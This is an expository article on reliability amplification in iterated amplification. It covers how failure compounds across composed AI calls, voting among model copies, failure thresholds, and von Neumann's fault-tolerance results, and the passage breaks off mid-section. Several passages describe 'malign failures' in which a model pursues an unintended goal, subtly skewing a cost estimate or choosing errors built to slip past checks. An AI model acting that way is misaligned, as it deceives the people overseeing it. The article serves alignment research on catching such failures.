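# Failure thresholds and capability costs in reliability amplification

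## Why combining many AI calls makes failure more likely

Reliability amplification is a proposed way to make an AI system fail less often by having several copies of it deliberate over the same decision. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2016 as the companion to capability amplification, which combines many runs of a weak model into a slower system that can do more than the model can alone. Each procedure can undo some of the other's gains, because every run that a combined system relies on is another chance for something to go wrong, and copies that spend time checking one another have less time for the task. Christiano hoped that alternating the two procedures would make an AI system both more capable and more reliable.

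### Splitting a question and imitating the result

Both procedures belong to a larger plan for training AI on questions that people cannot easily judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, where there is no good set of correct answers to train on. A developer could train a model to imitate human judgments, but those may be far from the best possible, and evidence about a transit system's long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

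In iterated amplification, a person first splits the question into parts. One copy of the current model compares the costs of the two designs, a second compares their usefulness, and a third looks for risks. Any of these parts can be split again in the same way. Cost, for instance, can be divided into construction, maintenance and disruption from building work. The person then weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. A *call* is one run of a model on one question or subquestion, and the *composition size*, N, is the number of calls the verdict depends on.

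Capability amplification is the general name for this step. It takes a policy, meaning any rule that maps inputs to outputs, and uses it as many times as necessary to build a better policy, which need not be efficient. Christiano imagined a model that runs in one second and a combined system that has a day to respond, which is enough time for about 86,000 calls even if they run one after another.

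Waiting a day for every answer is impractical, so developers train a fast model to imitate the slow combined system, a step called *distillation*. The new model learns only from questions and final answers. It learns to produce in one call roughly what used to take many, using whatever internal method training finds, and copies of it serve as the helpers in the next round. At the start, the helpers answer at random and the person does all the work. The model learns the simplest answers first, the person uses those to build slightly harder ones, and the model then learns these too. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

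### What it means for a call to fail

Christiano's argument about reliability uses a measure of how far a model falls short of being trustworthy. A benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves, whatever the input. In this setup, each call draws a policy at random from a source. The source is *ε-close to benign* if its total variation distance from some benign source is at most ε, which means that no event differs in probability between the two by more than ε. More simply, each call can be pictured as running a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε, called the *failure probability*.

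This picture is severe because, in the bad case, the policy is adversarial on every question. (Christiano treated inputs on which a model is likely to fail as a separate problem.) But it is also lenient, because it allows a benign policy to make mistakes. A call that overlooks a bridge repair, and so underestimates the cost of a tram line, has made an ordinary mistake. In a malign failure, the model works competently towards a goal that nobody intended. For example, it might alter the cost estimate just enough to make one design look best. Christiano worried mostly about malign failures. Unlike ordinary mistakes, which tend to scatter, they push in a consistent direction, and a competent adversary can choose the error that is hardest to notice.

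### How failures add up over calls and rounds

Suppose one of the calls in the transit comparison is adversarial. The person asked for help with maintenance costs because they couldn't manage the calculation alone, so they will probably add a false but plausible figure to the total without catching it. If the bad call was the one looking for risks, it can leave out the worst one, and the other answers may not reveal the omission. In later rounds, the person may also have copies of the model split up the question and weigh the answers, so the top-level call can itself be bad. The usual assumption, which the textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* spells out, is therefore that any single failure makes the whole process fail.

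The rest is short. If N calls fail independently, each with probability ε, then all of them are good with probability (1 − ε)^N, and the verdict is bad with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If each call independently fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten calls fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. This is nearly ten times the risk of a single call. In general, the chance of at least one failure in N calls with error rate ε is close to Nε while Nε is small. For longer chains at the same 1% error rate, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the chance that every step succeeds at 36.6% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a general upper bound of e^(−εN) on the chance of complete success, which is therefore unlikely once N is well past 1/ε.

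Independence is also an assumption, but dropping it cannot make failure much more likely. The chance that at least one call fails is at most Nε, however the calls depend on one another. This chance is lower if the calls tend to fail together, and it is just ε if they always do.

Distillation carries the higher failure probability into the next round. A model that perfectly imitates a system with a failure probability of 9.6% will also fail 9.6% of the time, and the next composition starts from that rate. After r rounds of N calls each, the failure probability is 1 − (1 − ε)^(N^r), the same as if the final answer depended on N^r calls to the original model. The figures below are for ten calls per round.

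| Rounds | Equivalent calls to the original model | Failure probability, starting from 1% | Failure probability, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

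Each tenfold increase in the model's initial reliability delays the collapse by one round, so starting with a model ten thousand times as reliable delays it by four. High initial reliability is therefore not enough for a plan that needs dozens of rounds.

How developers train the new model affects this risk. Imitation copies bad answers along with good ones. In reinforcement learning, the combined system would instead score the model's actions. An overseer that fails 1% of the time shifts the average score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a well-trained model should still avoid badly wrong actions. Christiano therefore thought reliability amplification was most clearly needed when training relies on imitation. He also noted that a learner that optimises imperfectly may still have some chance of making a bad decision, and that this chance could compound.

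The assumption that one bad part ruins the whole is cautious. If only a fraction q of bad parts spoil the combined answer, the failure probability grows by a factor of about qN per round instead of N. For example, if half of all bad parts are harmless, ten calls multiply the failure probability by about five each round, so the table would show the same pattern with slower growth. Growth stops only when qN is 1 or less, which for ten calls means that at least nine in ten bad parts must be harmless.

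### What experiments have measured

Mistakes, at least, do compound in practice. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tests of iterated amplification, the task was to apply a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items many times and report where a given item ended up. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person and answered a question about, say, 32 reshuffles by asking the model two questions about 16. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model alone was one level down, because several of the model's answers had to be right at once. The trained model always scored below the system it was imitating, a second loss that the table above leaves out.

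Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) start from the same calculation in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. A system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another and takes 1,048,575 moves with twenty disks. To have even odds of finishing without any error correction, a model would need an error rate of about one wrong move in 1.5 million.

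It is less clear that the failure rate stays constant over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does, based on data from the research organisation METR on software and research tasks of different lengths. In this model, a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model tested, and Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise.

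Ord gave up the idea in 2026, after later fits pointed to failure rates that decline as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves of this kind cannot establish whether the failure rate within a task is constant or declining. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. The average failure rate would therefore seem to decline even if each task had its own constant rate.

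In four experiments, Zhao also gave two openly available reasoning models the same problem at two lengths. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. An ε measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for one long run. Separate calls could avoid some of this effect because each needs only the material for its own part. Meyerson and colleagues give this as a reason to split tasks finely.

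All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes: a misplaced item, an illegal or wasted move, a program that does not work. Most experiments on voting and task splitting study such mistakes because they are common and easy to score, while malign failures are hopefully rare and are hard to recognise. The formula holds for both kinds of failure, but the value of q for ordinary mistakes may not apply to malign failures, because a check that catches most ordinary mistakes may catch very few errors that an adversary chose in order to get past it.

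### What reliability amplification asks for

Reliability amplification is meant to repair the damage between rounds. The task is to turn a source of policies that is ε-close to benign into a policy that is much closer to benign and about as capable. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, since a system that never answers does no harm. The builder may use any number of copies and any other available tools within a time limit, such as a day. In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss a decision and then vote.

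An alternative would be a form of capability amplification that never loses reliability, and some ways of splitting a task partly achieve this. In another of the 2018 experiments, the task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network. The algorithm that split the task asked the model for the first stop on the path, then tested whether that stop was next to the starting point. If it wasn't, the algorithm returned a question mark and did not use the answer. Even this test accepts a neighbouring stop that leads in the wrong direction, and it is hard to think of an equally clear-cut test for an estimate of what a tram line will cost to maintain.

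A procedure that kept qN at 1 or below would need good checks for every kind of subquestion while also making the system more capable. Christiano judged this strictly harder than reliability amplification and preferred to split the problem in two. Capability amplification can then reduce reliability somewhat in each round, as long as a separate step increases it by more.

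## The voting scheme and the failure rate below which it helps

The copies that check a decision come from the same source as the copy that made it, so any repair between rounds has to rely on copies that are themselves unreliable. Whether Christiano's vote among three copies helps depends mostly on how well good copies recognise a bad proposal and how many voted answers go into the next composition.

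### How three copies reach a decision

The scheme handles one decision at a time. It draws three copies independently from the source, and the copies talk for a while before each proposes an action. All three then cast approval votes, so each can vote for every proposal it finds acceptable, including its own. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles any tie.

Approval voting matters because a decision can have several good answers. Suppose two good copies propose different sensible sums for tram maintenance, and a bad copy proposes one that is far too low. If each copy could back only one proposal, all three might back their own, and a random tie-break would pick the bad sum a third of the time. With approval voting, the good copies can each back both sensible sums, which then get at least two votes each while the bad sum gets one.

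If all three copies are good, the outcome is good. If two or more are bad, they can approve each other's proposals, and Christiano treated the decision as a failure. In the remaining case, one copy is bad and two are good. The bad copy will presumably approve only its own proposal, so the result depends on the two good copies.

| How the two good copies vote | Approvals for the good proposals | Approvals for the bad proposal | Chance that the bad proposal wins |
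|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve only the good proposals | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each approves only its own | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both approve the good proposals, and one also approves the bad one | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Each approves its own, and one also approves the bad one | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both approve everything | 2 and 2 | 3 | 1 |

The overall chance that one bad copy beats two good ones is the *recognition failure*, δ. It is 0 if the good copies always vote as in the top row, and 1/3 if they do no better than choosing at random. It can exceed 1/3 if the bad copy is persuasive. How low δ can be depends on whether good copies can agree on what a good answer looks like.

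### What one vote does to the failure probability

With three independent draws, the chance of exactly one bad copy is 3ε(1 − ε)², the chance of exactly two is 3ε²(1 − ε), and the chance of three is ε³. The decision is therefore bad with probability

3δε(1 − ε)² + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³,

which is close to 3δε + 3ε² when ε is small. At ε = 1%, a group contains exactly one bad copy 2.9% of the time and two or more only 0.03% of the time. The case of a single bad copy is about a hundred times as common, so δ has a large effect.

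Christiano worked with orders of magnitude. He put the chance that at least one copy is bad at about 3ε and the chance that two are at order ε², with the failure probability staying at ε if the group picks at random. The exact formula and the thresholds below follow from his model by elementary probability, though he did not write the formula down or use a symbol for the quantity called δ here.

A random pick gains nothing because if each proposal wins a third of the time whatever its content, the winner is bad with probability ε, just like a single copy drawn from the source. Putting δ = 1/3 into the formula gives ε + ε² − ε³, which is slightly worse, because the formula assumes that two bad copies always win. With perfect recognition, δ = 0 and the result is 3ε² − 2ε³, the O(ε²) reduction that Christiano called basically the best case. A failure probability of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and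 one in a million falls to about three in a trillion.

For values of δ between these, the term 3δε dominates once ε is small. If δ is 10%, a vote cuts a 1% failure probability to 0.32%, but however small ε is, a vote never cuts it to less than 3δ, or 0.3, times its original value. Christiano thought this kind of constant-factor reduction was more likely than the best case, and hoped that the constant would be very good.

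Setting the formula equal to ε gives the failure threshold for a single vote. Voting lowers the failure probability when

ε < (1 − 3δ)/(2 − 3δ).

This threshold is 50% when δ = 0, 41% when δ = 10% and 9% when δ = 30%, and it reaches zero at δ = 1/3. A single vote can thus help even when the failure rate is quite high, at least if the good copies can do somewhat better than chance.

### The threshold of one half

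With δ = 0, the formula is an old result in computer engineering. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed computers for space and military use in which three identical modules do the same work and a circuit outputs the majority result. If each module works with probability R and failures are independent, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³. Voting helps only if R is above 0.5, and it reduces failure by a larger factor when the modules are more reliable. It lowers a 40% failure rate only to 35%, but reduces a 1% failure rate about thirtyfold.

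Below the threshold, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, but it does not change the threshold itself. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that if n independent voters are each right with probability p above one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). By this bound, 15 voters who each fail 10% of the time are enough to bring the majority's failure probability below 1%. If they each fail 40% of the time, the bound requires 231. When voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

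The threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. When there are more, the right answer only needs more votes than each wrong one, so it can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Malign failures are less likely to be split this way, so one half is the safer threshold for them.

### Voting on each call or on the combined answer

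Reliability amplification helps only if a full cycle of voting and composition ends with a failure probability below the ε it started from. A target failure rate of one half is misleading because the winner of a vote is only one part of the next combined answer, and distillation passes the failure probability of the whole combination on to the next model.

Suppose recognition is perfect, and three copies vote on each of the N calls before the person combines the results. Each voted call fails with probability about 3ε², so the combined answer fails with probability about 3Nε². This is less than ε when ε is below about 1/(3N).

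Now suppose three teams each answer the whole question using N calls and no votes, then vote on their three final answers. Each team fails with probability about Nε, and the vote fails with probability about 3(Nε)², or 3N²ε². This is less than ε only when ε is below about 1/(3N²).

| Arrangement, with perfect recognition | Failure threshold | Value for ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on one decision | 1/2 | not applicable |
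| Vote on each call, then combine N results | about 1/(3N) | 3.5% |
| Combine N calls, then vote on three combined answers | about 1/(3N²) | 0.35% |

(The values for ten calls come from the exact formulas. The approximations give 3.3% and 0.33%.)

Both arrangements of ten calls use 30 calls, so the difference comes only from where the votes take place. A vote on a single call goes wrong only if two copies fail on that call. With three pairs of copies for each of ten calls, 30 pairs of failures can spoil the answer. A vote on combined answers goes wrong if two teams fail anywhere, even on unrelated calls, such as a bad cost estimate in one team and a missed risk in another. Each of the three pairs of teams can fail in 10 × 10 such combinations, so 300 pairs of failures can spoil the answer.

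Lyons and Vanderkulk found the same advantage in hardware. In their example, a computer has to run for a period equal to its average time to failure, and it has only a 37% chance of doing so without failing. Using three such computers with a majority vote lowers the chance to 31%, because each computer is more likely to fail than not. But dividing the computer into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting on every module's output raises the chance to 95%. This assumes that the voting circuits never fail, an assumption they drop later in the paper.

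When votes and compositions alternate many times, the thresholds of 1/(3N) and 1/(3N²) apply to the same process at different points. A model that fails 0.35% of the time just before composition produces a combined answer that fails about 3.5% of the time, and a vote brings this back to 0.35%. The first step determines how reliable the initial model must be, so a model with a 1% failure probability can enter the cycle if the vote comes first, but not if composition does. In Christiano's code, the vote came directly before the step that combines calls.

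Whether voting helps also depends on what it is compared with. At ε = 1%, an answer combined from ten unvoted calls fails 9.6% of the time, and a vote among three such answers lowers this to 2.6%. That is an improvement for someone who wants only this one answer, but 2.6% is still above the original 1%, so the next round starts from a less reliable model than the last.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which each step needed the result of the one before. Without any votes or checks, the model made an error on about 4.9% of steps and finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. If the errors were independent and δ were 0, a vote of three on every step would cut the chain's failure probability to about 11%, while a vote among three whole chains would leave it almost unchanged at about 49%. Even 11% is more than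 twice the error rate of a single step, because 4.9% is above the threshold of about 2.1% for 16 calls. These projections are probably optimistic, because error rates in the experiment varied sharply between points in a chain, and voting helps least where errors are most common.

Voting on whole runs has also helped little in practice. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), taking the majority answer of three complete agent runs raised accuracy by only 0 to 2 percentage points. By comparison, a majority vote of three independent runs, each right 80% of the time, would gain 9.6 points on a question with two possible answers. The paper explains that an early wrong action commits a run to a bad path, and that different runs make the same wrong move. Voting earlier would keep one bad step from ruining a whole run, but it would not help with a step that most copies get wrong.

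### Ten calls per round

The table below shows the failure probability over several rounds of ten calls each, assuming perfect recognition and perfect distillation. In the middle three columns, three copies vote on each call before the results are combined. In the last column, the vote is among three combined answers.

| Rounds | Vote on each call, from 1% | Vote on each call, from 3% | Vote on each call, from 5% | Vote on combined answers, from 1% |
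|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 39% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.00000001% | 0.4% | 98% | almost 100% |

Without votes, a model that starts with a 1% failure rate fails 63% of the time after two rounds. With a vote on each call, it fails 0.03% of the time, and the improvement speeds up in later rounds. Each round with voting turns a failure rate of ε into about 3Nε², which squares the ratio of ε to the threshold 1/(3N). A model that starts at 0.3 of the threshold moves to about 0.09, then to 0.008. One that starts at 0.9 of the threshold improves slowly at first, and one that starts at 1.5 times the threshold gets worse at an increasing pace.

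Without voting, making the first model ten times as reliable only delays the collapse by one round. But if voting is used and δ = 0, once the failure rate falls below the threshold it stays there for any number of later rounds, as long as the rounds do not grow.

Smaller compositions have higher thresholds, as do compositions that tolerate some bad parts. If only a fraction q of bad parts spoil the combined answer, qN replaces N. With ten calls and half of failures harmless, the threshold is about 1/15, or 6.7%, so a model that starts with a 5% failure rate would improve.

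### When one bad copy sometimes wins

The picture is much less favourable when δ is above zero. A voted call then fails with probability of about 3δε + 3ε², and N of them together with about N times that. For the result to be less than ε, it must be the case that

ε < 1/(3N) − δ.

If δ is 1/(3N) or more, no positive ε satisfies this. One vote per call then has no failure threshold over a full cycle, and even an extremely reliable model becomes less reliable with each round. For a threshold to exist with ten calls, a bad copy must prevail over two good ones less than once in 30 times, and with a hundred calls, less than once in 300.

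If δ is 1%, ten-call rounds still help a model whose failure probability ε starts below about 2.3%. If ε starts at 1%, it falls to 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% over three rounds. That is far slower than the fall to 0.0002% with perfect recognition, because each round multiplies ε by at least 3Nδ, which is 0.3 here.

If δ is 5%, the same factor is 1.5. Each vote still removes most failures, but the ten calls that follow add back more than it removed. A model that starts with a failure probability of one in a million would pass 1% after about 23 rounds, compared with four or five without voting.

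In the best case, voting reduces the failure rate from ε to O(ε²), which more than offsets the failures added by any fixed number of calls N once ε is small enough. The main difference with a constant-factor reduction is that a smaller ε does not help, so the factor itself must be less than 1/N.

### Votes among the winners of votes

Repeating the procedure can improve a constant factor. Christiano suggested treating a group of three as a single, more reliable participant, drawing three such groups, and having them deliberate and vote. Two levels of voting need nine copies per call, and d levels need 3^d. If δ is the same at every level, each level multiplies a small ε by about 3δ, and a full cycle of N calls multiplies it by N(3δ)^d.

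This relaxes the requirement on δ from below 1/(3N) to below 1/3. The starting failure probability then only has to be below (1 − 3δ)/(2 − 3δ), the threshold for a single vote, provided the builder can use enough levels. For example, when δ is 5% and each round has ten calls, one vote per call raises a failure probability of 1% to 1.8%, while two levels lower it to 0.27%.

The number of copies needed rises steeply with δ. For rounds of ten calls, a δ of 10% is just low enough for two levels to work. At 20%, it takes five levels and 243 copies per call. At 30%, which is still better than chance, it takes 22 levels and about 31 billion copies per call, compared with the 86,000 one-second calls that could be made one after another in a day.

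The assumption that δ stays constant may also be too optimistic. A bad proposal that reaches the second level has already got past two good copies, perhaps because it is unusually convincing, and it may well get past the next ones too. Iteration works as calculated only if an error that escapes one level is no harder to catch at the next.

Comparisons between two candidate answers have the same structure. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ, a majority of r independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²), so in principle any advantage over chance is enough. On a set of software repair tasks, one open model had a measured advantage of 0.04, which rose to 0.09 when it could also see material from the code repository. If the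 advantage were the same for every pair and repeated comparisons were independent, reducing the error on one pair to 1% would take about 1,440 comparisons at an advantage of 0.04 and about 285 at 0.09. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a comparator with misleading preferences can make results worse.

When answers are simple enough to count, a single large vote is more accurate than nested small ones. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated error rates for both, using nine voters who each err 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Three groups of three, followed by a vote among the groups, reach the wrong verdict 3.02% of the time, compared with 1.96% for a flat vote of nine. Nesting discards information about how close each group's vote was, so four wrong voters can win if two are in each of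 two groups, whereas a flat vote takes five. If the voters share misleading evidence in one case out of ten and err 80% of the time in those cases, the error rates rise to 12.4% for the nested vote and 11.6% for the flat vote.

Large flat votes also take little extra compute to scale. With perfect recognition, going from three voters to five raises the threshold for a ten-call round from 3.5% to about 11%, because three voters now have to fail together. For longer chains, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of votes per step needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, as long as the right answer keeps a fixed lead over the most likely wrong one. They also show that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and aggregates answers at each step can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Meyerson and colleagues rely on the same effect in their million-step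 puzzle, where voting on every step remains workable in theory even as the error rate per step approaches one in ten.

Nested votes need more copies than a flat count because every level gives a bad copy another chance to win the argument. When δ is 10%, the number of copies per call has to grow roughly in proportion to N^0.9, so a composition ten times as large needs about eight times as many. A flat count avoids this growth but requires answers that match exactly. Two sensible maintenance budgets that differ by a few thousand euros would count as different answers, so Christiano's copies have to talk before they vote.

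## Thresholds when the vote itself can go wrong

A program can count approvals without error, but it can't summarise a discussion or decide whether two differently worded budgets amount to the same proposal. If an AI call does these jobs, the vote itself can fail. We write the probability of this as e, to distinguish it from ε, the failure probability of the copies that vote. The mathematics of this problem dates from the early years of electronic computing, when the components that checked for errors were as unreliable as the rest.

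### Von Neumann's recursion

John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine entirely from parts that sometimes fail, in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His parts were gates, which take a few yes-or-no signals and output one. Each gate independently gives the wrong output with probability e.

Without correction, such a machine gradually loses its information. One of von Neumann's examples is a memory made of a single gate whose output is fed back as its input. If the memory holds the right value with probability p, each cycle multiplies p − 1/2 by 1 − 2e. At e = 1%, the memory is right 57% of the time after 100 cycles, and in the long run it is no better than chance.

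His remedy was to run three copies of a computation and send their outputs to a majority gate, which is as faulty as every other gate. Suppose each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability x. At least two are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, the formula for a vote with perfect recognition. The output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

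x′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

The output of one layer of votes is the input of the next, so what happens in the long run depends on the fixed points, the values at which x′ = x. One of them is always ½, because a vote among coin flips is a coin flip. The others are

x = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))).

If e is below 1/6, these are real numbers on either side of ½, and an error rate that starts below ½ settles at the lower one. At e = 5%, for example, an initial error rate of 30% falls to 24%, 18%, 13% and 9% over four layers, and approaches 5.9% with more layers. If e is 1/6 or more, ½ is the only fixed point, so each further layer brings the error rate closer to ½, even if the first inputs were perfect.

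The threshold also follows from considering only inputs that are barely better than chance. Without noise, a three-input majority gate multiplies a small lead over chance by 1.5. The gate's noise then multiplies that lead by 1 − 2e, so the lead grows only if 1.5(1 − 2e) > 1, which again means e < 1/6.

### Why the error settles above zero

For small e, the lower fixed point is about e + 3e², so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the last gate. Voting corrects errors from earlier layers, but no later vote can correct an error in the last gate. Von Neumann noted that such a machine therefore can't be more reliable than the gate that produces its output.

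His gates are too lenient a model for malign failures in one respect. If the majority is wrong and the gate also fails, the two errors cancel and the output is right. A call that works against its users would hardly correct a bad verdict by accident. If a failed vote always produces a bad answer, the recursion becomes x′ = e + (1 − e)(3x² − 2x³), and the same algebra puts the threshold at 1/9 instead of 1/6. (Von Neumann did not consider this case.)

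| Failure probability of the vote, e | Error floor if a failed vote reverses the verdict | Error floor if a failed vote is always bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 31.1% | none, the error rises to 100% |

The starting error also matters in the last column. At e = 10%, the error climbs to 100% there too unless it starts below one third.

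*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates how a fallible voter affects a majority vote of three real models. On the harder of two sets of test cases, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 cases, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The majority vote made one error in 70. The paper uses the models' individual error rates to estimate the vote's overall failure probability, which is 3.5–6.1% if the voter never fails, 4.4–7.1% if it fails 1% of the time, and 13.1–15.5% if it fails 10% of the time. The range for GPT-5-mini alone was 0.05–3.6%, so the vote was not clearly better than the best model, although it did protect against the weakest model's errors.

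### What a faulty count does to a full cycle

Suppose a single call to the same model reads the three proposals and picks the winner. Then e equals ε, and the final answer fails with a probability slightly above ε, so the vote is no more reliable than a single proposal. Voting can help only if the step that picks the winner is more reliable than the voters, which is easy to achieve with a program that counts approvals and much harder with a model that has to interpret them.

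Composition makes the requirement far stricter. With perfect recognition, a voted call fails with probability of about e + 3ε², and an answer combined from N voted calls fails with about N times that. The total can be less than ε only if

e < 1/(12N²).

For ten calls, this means that the counting must go wrong in fewer than one vote in 1,200. If it goes wrong in one in 10,000, a model that starts with any failure probability below about 3.2% settles near 0.1%. This floor is roughly Ne, because each of the N counts in a composition can fail.

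Recognition failure, δ, lowers the limit further. If one bad copy beats two good ones 1% of the time, the largest tolerable e for ten calls drops from 0.083% to 0.041%. Recognition failure does harm only when the group contains a bad copy, so its effect shrinks as the model becomes more reliable, whereas a faulty count can spoil a vote even among three good copies, so its effect stays the same however reliable the copies are.

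Von Neumann faced the same conflict between computing and correcting. A computing gate may need all three of its inputs to be right, so its probability of error can be up to e + 3x. He therefore alternated layers that compute with layers that vote. This works only if e is below 0.73%, and for small e the error settles at about 4e. Voting several times between computing layers raises the limit to about 9.5%, according to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991).

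### Exact limits

Von Neumann had shown that one method stops working when gates fail 1/6 of the time, but a better arrangement of gates might have tolerated more. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that no formula built from three-input gates works if the gates fail a third of the time or more. A formula is a circuit in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller later proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for these formulas.

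Hajek and Weller based their argument on the simpler task of preserving one bit. If a function depends on enough inputs, at least one of them has to pass through many gates before it reaches the output. Hajek and Weller showed that when e is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate. Majority gates lose the bit in that case, so every other design built from three-input gates loses it too.

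Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. This gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches one half as k grows. For two inputs, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the exact threshold at about 8.9%.

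Hajek and Weller's construction for noise close to 1/6 assumes that every gate fails with probability exactly e, which they call being "reliably unreliable", because the design relies on some errors cancelling others. If gates may also fail less often than e, the threshold is only known to lie between 8.4% and 16.7%. An AI call's failure probability varies from question to question, so 8.4% is the safer figure to compare with.

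The other condition is that no output is used twice. A composition of AI calls can break this condition, for example when one cost estimate feeds into several later steps. For circuits that reuse outputs, *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) gives an upper limit of ½ − 1/(2√k) on the error rate of gates with k inputs, which is 21% for three inputs. Reliable computation is impossible above that limit, and may also be impossible at some error rates below it.

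### The price in copies and in time

In von Neumann's alternating design, each computing step needs three copies of everything that came before it, so a chain of μ steps takes about 3^μ gates. For 160 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he said was slightly more than the number of electrons in the universe.

He therefore proposed a second design, called multiplexing. It carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines, with many gates working on the lines in parallel. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each computing step, a correcting layer mixes the lines at random and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. When e is 0.5%, a step goes wrong about 3% of the time with 1,000 lines, but two or three times in ten billion with 10,000 lines.

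The error can fall far below e in this design because no single gate produces the answer. But someone still has to read the final bundle, so the answer can be this accurate only if that last count is reliable. The design also needs a lot of hardware. Von Neumann estimated that for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, each signal would need 14,000 lines, which he judged impractical with the technology of the time.

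Later designs need far fewer gates. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) reports that the number of gates need grow by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the original circuit's size. For a broad class of functions, a constant factor is enough. The paper also proves that the logarithmic factor is necessary for parity, the function that determines whether an odd number of the inputs are "yes".

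Parity is hard to compute reliably because changing any one input changes the answer. Suppose a circuit reads each input over three wires that each fail 1% of the time. All three wires are then wrong for about one input in a million. This hardly matters with a thousand inputs, but with ten million it will happen about ten times, and the circuit cannot detect which inputs are affected. The number of wires per input must therefore grow logarithmically with the number of inputs. The same reasoning applies to a composition of AI calls under the cautious assumption that any bad call spoils the verdict. Zhao and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in the number of votes per step for long chains of calls.

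Fault tolerance also takes time, since correcting layers must run between computing layers. Pippenger proved that fault-tolerant formulas need more layers than formulas that don't tolerate faults. In von Neumann's approach, a layer of votes roughly squares the error and a computing layer can triple it, so only a few computing layers fit between corrections. At e = 0.1%, Hajek and Weller put the share of correcting layers at roughly 31%. The proven minimum was only 0.2%, so much of this delay may be avoidable. As e approaches 1/6, the limit of what von Neumann's approach can tolerate, nearly every layer has to be a correcting one.

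### Votes sent through unreliable messages

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) applies similar mathematics to groups of AI agents arranged in a tree. Each group votes on a yes-or-no question and sends the result to a higher group, which votes in turn. The votes travel in short messages. If the receiver misreads a message with probability e, the message's reliability is γ = 1 − 2e.

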